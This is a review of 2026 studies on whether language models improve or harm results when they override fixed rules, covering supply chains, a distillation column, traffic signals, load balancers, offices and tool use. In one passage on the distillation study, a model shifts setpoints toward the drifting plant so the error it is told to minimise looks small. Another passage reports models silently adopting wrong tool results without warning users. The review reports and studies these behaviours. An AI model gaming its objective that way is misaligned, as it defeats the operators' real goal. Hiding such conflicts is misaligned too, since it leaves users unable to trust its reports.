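A storm warning, like Meehl's broken leg, seems an ideal reason to override a rule. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested models' responses to such warnings in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, using a four-company supply chain in which a port between the factory and the importer had a 50% chance of closing for three days. The first warning gave that probability six days before the possible closure, and an update four days later changed it to 70% or 30%.

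The models placed orders without a recommendation. For comparison, the study ran a rule that ordered up to a fixed target, with and without extra stock during the warning. The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a closure, so a 50% chance of closure means an expected shortage of 6 units. The best response was to add less stock than that. Over 1,000 sequences of customer demand, raising the importer's target by half the expected shortage saved 6.3 cost units per run, about 1% of the total. Raising it by the full expected shortage saved nothing, and building up extra stock at all four companies never reduced costs.

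Overriding the rule could therefore improve results only slightly here, but could make them much worse. The table shows what the four models did on ten demand sequences. Extra orders are measured relative to the rule when it covered the full expected shortage, on the path where the update raised the risk.

| Who placed the orders | Extra orders during the warning | Change in cost due to the warning |
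|---|---|---|
| Rule covering half the expected shortage | about 0.5 | −7.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | +169.4 |

The increases for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant, while those for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. On average, no model's supply chain benefited even when the port closed. False alarms caused between 44% and 90% of the losses, because nobody could cancel the extra orders once the storm turned away.

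Three of the models also built up stock at the retailer and the wholesaler, which don't receive goods through the port directly. In Sonnet's chain, the wholesaler's orders depleted the importer's stock just before the port closure cut it off. Sonnet took the least account of goods already on the way and placed only 27% of its extra orders on the two days when they could still arrive before the closure.

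These models are newer than those in InventoryBench, though Joo and colleagues ran them at a low reasoning setting with a single prompt. In normal weather, all four placed steadier orders than customers did, unlike the small models in MANGO Arena. But their supply chains cost 4% to 77% more than the rule's, mainly because Opus and Sonnet held more stock.

The experiment shows that having relevant information the rule lacks does not guarantee a good override. It can't show what the same models would have done if they had seen the rule's order. A recommendation that already counted the goods in transit might have stopped Sonnet from ordering them twice, but the retailer would not have learned from it that a closed port was the importer's problem.

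## Does model supervision help in plants, traffic, buildings and computer systems?

The closest industrial counterpart to the inventory experiment is a simulated distillation column. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model choose the column's setpoints every five minutes. The model cut the error by almost two-thirds when the column had to reach its setpoints from unfamiliar conditions, but raised it about tenfold when the column only had to stay at them after a disturbance. Experiments with traffic signals, web servers and buildings often report gains, but several use a weak baseline, and none gives the model a recommended action to accept or replace.

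### Two tasks on a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Vapour rises while liquid runs down, and the light component, which boils more easily, collects at the top. Rosenthal simulated Column A, a standard test case with 40 stages and two components. The operator wants the top product to contain 99% light component and the bottom product 1%. A controller can adjust how much liquid flows back in at the top and how much vapour rises from the bottom. Both flows affect both products, so a correction at one end disturbs the other.

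As in the office building, a fast controller holds the setpoints, here one for each product, and a slower supervisor chooses them. Rosenthal ran the same column through the same disturbances with three kinds of control:

| Set-up | Who chooses the setpoints | What adjusts the flows |
|---|---|---|
| PID | The operator, once | Two PID controllers |
| MPC | The operator, once | Linear model-predictive control |
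| Model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every five minutes | Linear model-predictive control |

Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict the effects of possible moves, then picks the best sequence. Linear MPC treats effects as proportional to moves, which is accurate only near the conditions for which an engineer fitted the model.

Every five minutes, DeepSeek received the compositions, flows, feed conditions and accumulated error, and returned two setpoints and a reason for them. A deterministic check sent back impossible pairs, such as a top setpoint below the bottom one. Each run lasted an hour and included 12 decisions.

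If the rule is to keep the operator's setpoints, the model overrides it whenever it sends different ones, and MPC with fixed setpoints is the baseline for following the rule alone. The experiment differs from a full override test because the model wrote its own setpoints at each step instead of accepting or replacing a recommended pair.

Rosenthal tested 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition away from the column's normal operating point. In one task, the column started with flows suited to normal conditions and had to reach the operator's setpoints. In the other, it started on target, and after five minutes the feed flow changed by 20% or the feed composition by 10%. The error is the distance from the operator's specification, summed over the hour.

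| Task | Error with the model ÷ error with MPC alone | Upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the setpoints | 0.351 | 0.361 |
| Stay there after a disturbance | 10.18 | 16.03 |

These ratios compare the 95th percentile of each set-up's errors, so they describe bad runs better than typical ones.

Rosenthal explains the gain by saying that linear MPC works poorly far from the conditions it was fitted to, and that a supervisor can compensate by changing the setpoints. No single tuning of the MPC did well both near the normal operating point and far from it, and Rosenthal compared the language model with a tuning that suited the distant conditions. But the study didn't include a controller that changes its settings with the operating point or one that uses a nonlinear model of the column, though both are standard remedies for this weakness. As with the lost orders in InventoryBench, repairing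 the rule might have removed much of the language model's advantage.

The gain is also less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests, because about 416 of the model's 800 runs on this task failed. If the error figures exclude those runs, they overstate the model's performance.

### Were the overrides worse than doing nothing?

Rosenthal also had the model choose the setpoints for the PID controllers at the normal operating point. This is the cleanest comparison with the rule alone, because the PID controllers were the same in both cases. The table shows the error with the operator's fixed setpoints and the median error over ten runs with the model.

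| Disturbance | Fixed setpoints | Model chooses setpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow up 20% | 0.331 | 1.020 |
| Feed flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.549 |
| More light component in the feed | 0.018 | 0.139 |
| Less light component in the feed | 0.018 | 0.147 |

The model's choices made the error 1.8 to 8 times as large. Improving the rule instead, by replacing the PID controllers with linear MPC, cut the total error to about a seventh under normal conditions.

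Some runs accidentally provided a similar comparison for the MPC. In these runs, a safety gate rejected every setpoint the model proposed after the first, so the column ran on the operator's values throughout. When the feed flow fell by 20%, the error was 0.061 in these runs and 0.198 when the model's choices took effect. When the feed contained less of the light component, the errors were 0.007 and 0.013, respectively. When the feed contained more of it, the model kept the operator's setpoints by itself, and the error was the same.

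### Setpoints that followed the plant

The worst failures occurred at one operating point, where a 20% rise in feed flow pushed the bottom product away from its specification. In 6 of 10 runs, the model responded by moving the setpoint towards the product's current composition. This weakened the controller's correction, so the column drifted further and the model moved the setpoint again. In one run, the bottom product contained 69% light component when it should have contained 1%.

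At a second operating point, the same thing happened at the top of the column in 5 of 10 runs. The model lowered the purity setpoint as the purity fell, and its explanations described this.

The prompt included an instruction to minimise the accumulated error but no definition of error. Error could mean the distance from the operator's specification or from whatever setpoint was in force. Under the second reading, the model could easily succeed by moving the setpoint to the plant's current state. A building supervisor could make the same mistake by lowering the target from 21 to 19 °C because the offices have cooled to 19 °C. This resembles moving the funnel over the last landing spot in Deming's funnel experiment.

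Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction to the prompt and repeated 30 runs.

| Operating point | Runs that followed the plant, before → after | Median error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom product drifts | 6 of 10 → 0 of 10 | 6.40 → 0.126 |
| Top product drifts | 5 of 10 → 0 of 10 | 2.41 → 0.100 |
| No following | 0 of 10 → 0 of 10 | 0.079 → 0.037 |

At the first operating point, the model kept the operator's setpoints at all 12 decisions in each of ten repeated runs. The new instruction thus reduced the override rate to zero, and the model did better by following the rule. This is good evidence that a poorly worded objective caused the failure, but it doesn't show that the model can make useful overrides during a disturbance.

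Rosenthal kept the original prompt for the main results, so the tenfold ratio includes runs with this failure, and a better prompt might reduce that ratio considerably. The 30 repeated runs covered only disturbances. Nobody has tested whether the new instruction would preserve the model's advantage in reaching the setpoints. That advantage may come from departing from the operator's values.

A second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, repeated only part of the pattern. It also did worse than MPC alone after disturbances, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 10. On the task of reaching the setpoints, only 33 of its 800 runs finished. Those runs had low errors, but Rosenthal doesn't count them as confirmation because so few finished. The same selection problem affects DeepSeek's result on this task, though less severely. The two models also ran with different sampling and reasoning settings,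 so the gap between them may not come from the models themselves. All the evidence comes from a single simulated column.

### Choosing traffic signals

At a junction with traffic lights, the controller repeatedly decides which movements get a green light. MaxPressure, a well-known rule, compares the queues approaching the junction with the queues beyond it and picks the set of movements with the largest difference. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared MaxPressure with four small, fast chat models in a traffic simulator: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models chose the next green light every five seconds for half an hour, without a recommendation from any rule, so this was a model-alone test.

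The table gives mean waiting times in seconds, averaged over three traffic patterns. The last column shows the range across the four models.

| Network | Fixed timetable | MaxPressure | Longest queue first | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One artificial junction | 19.40 | 6.00 | 6.03 | 3.32–3.88 |
| One junction in Cologne | 8.98 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Grid of four junctions | 8.34 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.32–0.77 |
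| Three junctions in Cologne | 6.24 | 0.98 | 53.55 | 0.98–37.26 |

All four models beat MaxPressure at the artificial junction and on the grid. On the two Cologne networks, GLM matched or slightly beat MaxPressure, and the other three models did worse than MaxPressure. But on the grid, giving a green light to the longest queue worked nearly as well as GLM and better than the other three models, so part of the models' advantage over MaxPressure there reflects a poor choice of rule.

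Waiting time is also an incomplete measure of traffic performance. At the artificial junction, DeepSeek had the shortest waits but the fewest completed journeys, at 351 an hour compared with 399 under MaxPressure.

DeepSeek's average of 37 seconds on the three Cologne junctions has a standard deviation of 62, which suggests two normal runs and one in which traffic almost stopped. The longest-queue rule had a similar breakdown. MaxPressure accounts for the queues beyond each junction, and its results on the Cologne junctions hardly varied. A model that received MaxPressure's choice as a recommendation might have avoided the jam, but the experiment didn't test this.

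How the traffic data is prepared can matter more than which controller is used. Zhang and colleagues also tested two "typed decision models", which choose from a list of options without writing text. At the artificial junction, the average wait with Jev was 297 seconds when the model received separate figures for each lane, but 3.65 seconds when software first grouped the same queues and waits by green light. The same change reduced the average wait with GPT-6 Luna Decisions from 409 to 4.37 seconds.

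Response time would be a problem on real roads. GLM typically took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per call, and the software called it for one junction at a time, so a full set of decisions for the four-junction grid would take longer than the five seconds available. Parallel calls could solve this, although GLM's slowest calls took about three seconds or more.

### Telling the rule about an accident

When an accident blocks a road, MaxPressure still measures a long queue there and may give a green light to cars that can't move. This is a case like Meehl's broken leg, because the rule doesn't take the accident into account. In *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 read a short incident report and adjusted the controller's estimates of how much traffic each lane can carry. MaxPressure or an MPC controller then chose the lights as usual. This is the parameter arrangement,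 since the model never picks a light itself.

The table shows the average delay per vehicle, in seconds, at one simulated junction. In the last column, the model could also consult six earlier incident reports with expert advice. Where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced different results, the table gives both.

| Situation | Controller untouched | Model without earlier reports | Model with earlier reports |
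|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, heavy traffic, MaxPressure | 305.5 | 262.8 | 232.3 |
| Accident, heavy traffic, MPC | 215.9 | 190.2 | 185.3 |
| Roadworks, heavy traffic, MPC | 135.9 | 126.6 and 136.9 | 121.6 |
| Roadworks, moderate traffic, MPC | 54.8 | 55.2 and 59.8 | 49.5 |

When given earlier reports, the models reduced delay in every case, by up to 24%, but without the reports they sometimes did worse than the untouched controller. In one published example, roadworks had closed a lane completely, but the model only halved the lane's weight when it had no earlier reports. It set the weight to zero when given a report with advice to do this for closed lanes.

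These results support using a language model to turn news into numbers that a rule can use, but they don't show that the task needs one. The model received the time, place and type of each incident, and ordinary software could set a closed lane's weight to zero from the same information. Wei and colleagues compared the model only with a controller that had no information about the incident. A language model should be more valuable for unusual reports, and they tested two kinds for which the database had no precedent, involving ambulances and slow pedestrians. In heavy traffic under MaxPressure, the average ambulance delay fell from 97.6 seconds to zero. With DeepSeek-V3 and MaxPressure, 84% of the slow pedestrians got across in time the first time the model handled the problem, and 99% did the second time, after another call to a model had produced a critique of the first attempt.

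Real-world evidence for any of these uses is scarce. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 transport systems built around large AI models. In 14 of them, feedback from traffic changed the model's later decisions, but researchers had tested 13 of those only in simulation. None was in sustained routine use or had substantial evidence about its robustness and failures. Sabir and colleagues recommend using the models to interpret information and coordinate specialist tools, while those tools or accountable people keep low-level control and final authority.

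### Removing faulty servers

A load balancer distributes incoming requests among several servers. HAProxy, a common one, can send requests to each server in turn, but it may keep using a server that fails only some of the time. Chauhan and Pendyala (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, asked language models to find such servers. Throughout each ten-minute run, about a third of the servers failed 5% of their requests.

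Every ten seconds, the model received each server's error rate. It could reduce a server's share of the traffic or drain the server, which means sending it no new requests. Software limited the model to three actions and one newly drained server per decision.

Chauhan and Pendyala tested 15 open-weight models in 224 runs. Models with more than about 3 billion active parameters (the numbers a model uses at any one time) cut the errors that users saw by a median of about 88%. Most smaller models were unreliable. The smallest never drained a server, and in the worst run, users saw nearly eight times as many errors with another small model as with HAProxy alone. The 3-billion threshold is approximate, since one model with 2 billion active parameters did well and one with 3 billion did not.

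However, the baseline was a policy that never did anything, and the task was easy for a rule. Healthy servers never failed. To score the models, Chauhan and Pendyala identified the faulty servers by checking which ones had returned any errors, which was correct in every run. A short script could have applied the same test and drained those servers. The prompt also included a suitable rule, which was to halve the traffic of any server with persistent errors. The experiment shows that models above a certain size can follow such instructions fairly well, but it can't show that they improve on a rule.

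Many models also undid their own correct decisions. In 149 runs, the model had at some point drained every faulty server and no healthy ones, but in 83 of those runs it had partly reversed this by the end. The feedback loop encourages such reversals, which Chauhan and Pendyala describe as the model second-guessing itself. A drained server receives no requests, so its error rate falls to zero, and the prompt said to restore traffic gradually once a server's error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals. Draining a server thus removed the evidence for draining it, as with the supermarket orders that managers cut too far. Sending the drained server a few test requests would show whether it had recovered.

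Removing servers also slowed the system down, because the remaining ones had to handle all the traffic. With the larger models, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 40 milliseconds, up from about 16, though the median barely changed. Whether removing servers is worthwhile depends on how much an occasional error matters compared with an occasional delay. Giving faulty servers less traffic instead of none would keep more capacity available but cause a few more errors.

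More reasoning didn't help. Models with optional reasoning cut errors by about 86% whether it was on or off, but with it on, most runs fell behind the ten-second schedule. GPT-OSS 20B did worst at its highest reasoning setting, where it took about 18 seconds per decision, completed fewer than half of its 60 decisions and cut errors by 74%, compared with 88.5% at the lowest setting. When a model supervises a fast loop, the delay from extra reasoning may outweigh any improvement in its decisions.

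### Heating and cooling in a real office

Office-in-the-Loop, an experiment by Sawada and colleagues, is the main field evidence for language models in building control. A model that processes images and text received occupants' comments, sensor readings and heat maps of the office, and chose the heating and cooling setpoints. According to Neubauer and colleagues, the experiment ran in a working office over two periods spanning about seven and a half weeks and used 47.9% less energy than the baseline. *ThermoLLM* adds that discomfort fell by 26.3% against the same baseline and that the heat maps made no significant difference.

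We can't credit the model with the saving of almost half unless we know how well the building ran before. Many offices heat or cool empty rooms, and a better timetable would save some of that energy without a language model. The experiment also didn't cover a full year of weather, and it tested a model on its own.

Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and classified none as ready for industry use. They rated three as nearly ready. Two of those describe the Office-in-the-Loop experiment, and the third is about extracting information from building documents. Only four studies reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation.

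*ThermoLLM* compared its five-zone planner with standard controllers and other language-model methods in six simulated combinations of climate and season. The planner ranked first in all six on a score that combines energy use and comfort, though the rankings don't show how large its advantage was.

### Which experiments tested overrides?

Only the distillation study measured how much departing from a fixed recommendation helped or hurt within the same control system, and even in that study the model didn't receive the recommendation as something to accept or reject.

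| System | Model | What the model could change | Baseline | Result | Override test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column, reaching setpoints | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Two setpoints, every 5 minutes | MPC with fixed setpoints | Error about 65% lower, but about half the runs failed | Nearly |
| Distillation column, disturbances | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Two setpoints, every 5 minutes | MPC with fixed setpoints | Error about 10 times as high | Nearly |
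| Distillation column, disturbances | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Two setpoints, every 5 minutes | PID with fixed setpoints | Error 1.8 to 8 times as high | Nearly |
| Traffic signals | Four small chat models | Next green light, every 5 seconds | MaxPressure and other rules | Better on two networks, mostly worse on two | No, model alone |
| Traffic signals after incidents | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | The controller's lane capacities | Same controller, unaware of the incident | Delay 4% to 24% lower after accidents and roadworks, with earlier reports | No, parameter arrangement |
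| Load balancer | 15 open-weight models | Each server's share of traffic | Policy that never acts | About 88% fewer errors with larger models | No, model alone |
| Real office | Multimodal model | Heating and cooling setpoints | The experiment's baseline operation | 47.9% less energy | No, model alone |
| Simulated five-zone office | ThermoLLM's language model | Zone setpoints, every 15 minutes | Standard controllers and other language-model methods | Ranked first in six scenarios | No, model alone |

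## Can models tell when the rule is wrong?

A model that can override the rule can err by following a wrong recommendation, such as 55 °C for an empty building, or by replacing a right one. The break-even condition compares these two errors.

Most of the evidence on whether models can tell when a rule is wrong comes from single decisions and from software agents that answer questions, fix code or serve customers. It shows how models treat an answer they didn't produce, but the error rates can't be applied to a heating loop.

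### Following wrong answers

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models tools and altered the tools' results. It also checked which questions each model could answer correctly without a tool.

| Tool | Altered results the models adopted | Adopted where the model was right unaided | Lowest and highest model, where right unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | Gemini 3.7 Flash 21.3%, GPT-5.4 nano 76.4% |
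| Summary by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% | Gemma 4 31B 14.1%, Gemma 4 12B 49.0% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% | Muse Glimmer 30B 4.7%, GPT-5.4 nano 60.2% |

A model that doesn't know an answer has good reason to use a search result, so the third column is the better measure of following too readily. (Yang and colleagues call it the "override rate", because the tool's answer overrides the model's.)

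The code tool is most like a rule because it returns a calculated number. The researchers multiplied or divided each result by a factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93% of the problems unaided, but it gave the altered number for 49% of those it could solve. When the errors were larger, up to about a hundredfold, they still appeared in 24.5% of answers on average. The models adopted the same wrong numbers much less often when the user supplied them than when the tool did.

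Trusting a code tool is usually sensible, because working code rarely gets arithmetic wrong, and a good rule deserves similar trust. But the models could have caught many of these errors by doing the arithmetic themselves. Telling them to verify results made them adopt errors less often with all three tools, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the results were correct.

Stronger models also followed wrong search results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of them on a subset of the questions, including 33% to 40% where they had been right without the tool.

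Advice from people has a similar effect. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six benchmarks, phrased as an opinion ("I think the issue is in...") rather than an order. The table shows scores with and without the bad advice on three of the benchmarks.

| Model | Customer service | Command-line tasks | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 → 65.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 |
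| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 → 53.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 78.0 → 70.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 → 67.2 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 90.0 → 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 80.5 → 64.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 generally resisted misleading advice best, though not on software bugs. The command-line comparison is slightly uneven because each Gemini model wrote its own misleading advice, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the advice for Claude and GPT. In the customer service tasks, the simulated customers would drop their bad idea if the model objected, but scores still fell by 11% to 37%. An instruction warning models about such advice helped only partly.

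The advice in this test was always wrong, so a model that ignored all advice would have done perfectly. A test of overrides also has to include good advice.

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a rule's recommendation. At a large logistics company, auditors approve or reject appeals about liability for damaged parcels, and the researchers wrote rules based on the auditors' past decisions. On 139 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 82.7% correctly without rules but only 74.1% with the first draft of the rules in its prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 84.2% to 77.0%. Revised rules lowered Opus's accuracy less, but both models still did best without rules. Kimi K2.5, a weaker model on this task, gained 22.8 percentage points from the first draft, much as the equation's table had helped the weaker of Melton's counselors.

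### Departing from a good policy

*Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) provides some evidence of the opposite error. In its main test, an agent helps simulated customers with phone problems, such as being unable to send picture messages. The agent can look up the account, ask the customer to check a setting, fix a fault or transfer the customer to a human.

Vatsa and Eiers reduced each conversation to a few facts, such as which checks remained. They estimated how likely each fault was and how many turns each check took, then computed the fixed rule with the lowest expected cost.

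The controller solved 79% of the tasks without a language model. Qwen3.8-27B alone solved 29%. It failed mostly because it handed customers to a human when there were still checks to try. When the controller made every decision it could and Qwen handled the remaining turns, they solved 96%.

The researchers also described the computed policy in the prompt and let the model decide each move, which is close to the override arrangement. This worked better than the model alone but worse than having the controller carry out the policy. Some of the gap may come from the format, since a whole policy in a prompt is harder to apply than one recommended action per turn.

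Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, had much less room to improve because it solved 96% of the tasks by itself. Adding the controller let it solve two more, and the main benefit was a cut of about 98% in model calls and cost. Opus did not choose its checks very efficiently, and tended to ask about the most common fault only after asking about faults that never occurred. But in this task the order of the checks mattered little as long as the agent made all of them.

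Vatsa and Eiers also computed an ordering policy for InventoryBench that uses no language model. It beat every published method, which would include the override arrangement. They kept test data apart from development less strictly than in the phone tests, so this result is less certain. But it supports the suspicion that a better ordering rule could have achieved much of the gain from overriding the original one.

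### Do models distrust algorithms?

Models trained on human writing might have picked up people's distrust of algorithms. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) looked for this distrust in eight models in mid-2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight rated the expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

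When the models had to choose, however, most favoured an algorithm over an expert, even when the algorithm was the worse predictor. Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. When the expert was better, the smaller model in each family still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time.

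These findings are already out of date. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. Average trust ratings for experts and algorithms were now close, and the algorithm got the higher rating more often. The models usually bet on the better predictor. According to the study's regressions, a smaller model's chance of choosing correctly when the expert was better rose from about 31% to about 93%. A slight preference for the algorithm may remain, but it was not statistically significant.

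A designer therefore has no reason to assume that a current model will distrust a formula just because it is a formula. The experiment doesn't settle how a model weighs a formula against its own judgement, which it has to do when it can override a rule.

### Does stated confidence govern what a model does?

The bets in 2024 contradicted the trust ratings, and other evidence also suggests that a model's stated beliefs can differ from its actions. In the experiment with altered tools, models often called a tool again after a wrong result, as if they had detected an error. Some reasoning traces contained doubts about the result and even the correct value, but the final answer still gave the altered one. Yang and colleagues report that the models rarely warned the user about the conflict.

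Vatsa and Eiers found a related gap in a simulated coding task where they knew the true probability of each outcome. They asked a language model to estimate these probabilities, then used an algorithm to compute the best decisions from its estimates. These decisions were as good as those based on the true probabilities. The model did worse when it chose for itself, even though it had the information it needed to choose well.

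This suggests asking the model for an estimate and letting software decide whether to override. Suppose again that sending 35 °C to the office building saves €10 if the building is closed and costs €40 if it is open. The override then saves money on average only if the chance of a closure is above 80%. If a model estimates that chance at 60% and sends 35 °C anyway, its action contradicts its estimate. Software that compares the estimate with the 80% threshold would prevent this.

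The comparison is reliable only if the model's estimate is accurate. Handschuh and colleagues advise against relying on a model's confidence. To justify an exception, a designer would need records showing that buildings were closed on about 80% of the mornings when the model put the chance of closure at 80%. At one closure every 50 days, collecting those records could take years.

### How often are overrides right?

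*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) lets models override a system that tracks what people in a story know. A typical question is where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were out of the room. The model helps translate the story into facts, and fixed rules determine what each character saw and therefore believes. The model then checks the resulting proof.

The audit could not change the answer in one set of runs, while in the other, a model that rejected a proof could replace the answer with its own. Allowing overrides lowered average accuracy for every model tested, and stronger models were not reliably better auditors. Many of the rejected proofs were correct, and override precision was low. Qian and colleagues define override precision in one place as the share of overrides that gave the right answer, and in another as the share of wrong proofs that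 the model caught and overrode.

With the proofs protected, the system's average accuracy was between 92% and 96%, depending on the model. Even an auditor with some skill would find it hard to improve on a rule this accurate by overriding it. Suppose a model in the office building recognises 90% of closures but mistakes 5% of ordinary days for closures. Over 100 days that include two closures, it would turn the heating down correctly about twice and wrongly about five times. Most of its overrides would be mistakes, even though it can tell closed days from open ones fairly well.

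Models were much more useful where the fixed rules couldn't interpret the story. On the BigToM benchmark, the rules alone answered 6.75% of the questions correctly, while the version that used Qwen3-32B answered 95.42%. But a model that interprets stories the rules can't handle can still be bad at judging whether a rule's answer is right.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, give enough detail to count useful and harmful overrides. They studied agents that operate phone apps. At each of 3,000 recorded steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed up to three actions, and its first choice counted as the recommendation. An evaluator received the predicted next screen for each action and picked an action. The recommendation came from a language model instead of a fixed rule, and no choice affected later steps.

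Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the first choice at 797 steps. At 366 of these, the change turned either a wrong action into a right one (a repair) or a right action into a wrong one (a disruption). The table shows the number of repairs and disruptions implied by each evaluator's net effect on accuracy.

| Evaluator | Wrong actions repaired | Right actions spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
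| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 220 | about 146 | +2.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 190 | about 140 | +1.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judging its own proposals | about 65 | about 107 | −1.4 points |

Opus corrected about 13% of the wrong recommendations and replaced about 11% of the right ones with wrong ones. Its overrides raised accuracy overall because 56% of the recommendations were wrong. If a rule were right 90% of the time and the two rates stayed the same, the overrides would lower accuracy by almost nine percentage points.

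### Looking for a warning sign

A designer could block harmful overrides if a signal distinguished them from useful ones in advance. Tang and colleagues tested several candidate signals by measuring how often each ranked a randomly chosen useful override above a randomly chosen harmful one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The best signals compared the predicted screen with the screen that followed the correct action. One of them ranked the pair correctly 73% of the time for Sonnet and 75% for Opus, but that second screen isn't available before a system acts. Of the signals available beforehand, the best for the two Claude models was the probability that the prediction model assigned to its own predicted screen, at 59% to 60%. Overrides were also slightly more useful when the proposing model's confidence in its first choice was low. The evaluator's score for its chosen action was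 only a little better than guessing. No signal available before acting was consistently informative for all three evaluators.

Training worked better than looking for a single signal. Tang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B on about 26,000 recorded decisions to score proposed actions directly, without predicting screens. The trained model raised accuracy on the same 3,000 steps by 6.3 points, compared with 2.5 for Opus. They then used it to choose actions in complete phone tasks, where each action did affect the next screen.

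| Model proposing the actions | Tasks completed with its first choices | With the trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.1% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 46.6% |

The gain was smallest for the best proposer, which left fewer mistakes to repair. A control loop could provide similar training data if engineers had recorded which actions were right, but a heating log usually contains only what happened after the rule's action.

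Another option is to require a margin of confidence. In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a model argue over a question, and a formula calculates the strength of each answer from the arguments for and against it. A separate call to a model then judges the discussion without seeing those strengths. The judge can override the formula only if its confidence in its preferred answer exceeds the confidence the formula assigns to the winning answer by a set margin. Removing a single argument must also be enough to make the judge's answer win, without changing the rest of the calculation too much.

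With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, this step changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any of seven benchmarks. Over all 2,454 questions, the gated overrides produced a net gain of about two correct answers. These totals could hide repairs and disruptions that cancelled each other out.

### Overriding a default that is usually right

The parcel company's final system ran its rules as ordinary software. When the rules didn't determine an outcome, the software approved the appeal. Zha and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do better on these cases.

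| Cases | Rules alone | With Opus | Share sent to Opus | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to tune the rules | 79.6% | 78.6% | 13.3% | 44 → 59 |
| 1,462 held out | 77.3% | 74.4% | 15.6% | 59 → 140 |
| 894 from a recent week | 76.8% | 72.5% | 19.7% | 86 → 96 |

Accuracy fell further on the sets where Opus decided more cases, and Zha and colleagues describe this as a steady decline. But they did not vary how many cases Opus decided within each set, so the larger losses may come from other differences between the sets.

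Their explanation is that Opus rejected too many appeals, given that about 75% deserved approval. If 75 of 100 undecided appeals deserve approval, approving all of them gets 75 right, while a model that judges both good and bad appeals correctly 70% of the time gets only 70. Replacing an approval with a rejection raises accuracy only if the rejection is right more than half the time. The figures imply that Opus added about 120 rejections in the held-out set, and only about 39 were right.

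This explains the first two sets but not the recent week. Opus got about 38 more cases wrong there but made only 10 more wrong rejections, so most of the loss must have another cause.

The comparison may also favour the rules. The auditors' decisions served as the correct answers, but the auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding, which could have swayed them. Accuracy also counts a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad. Approving every appeal would have scored 76.6% on the held-out set, less than a percentage point below the rules, without catching any bad appeals. If bad approvals are expensive, the company might accept more wrong rejections to prevent them.

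The result also depends on where the cases come from. The company had adjusted its rules over 22 days to suit its normal traffic. On the separate set of 139 cases, where the first-draft rules had misled Opus, the finished software scored 74.1% and Opus without any rules scored 82.7%. A designer who tested on only one set would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

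## How can override authority be limited?

A designer who lets a language model override a rule can still limit how far the model departs from the recommended action, how quickly it changes course, when it may act, and what it has to show first. Each limit depends on something that works without the model. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) points out that a system can rely less on a model only if it can rely more on another component, which in this case is the rule.

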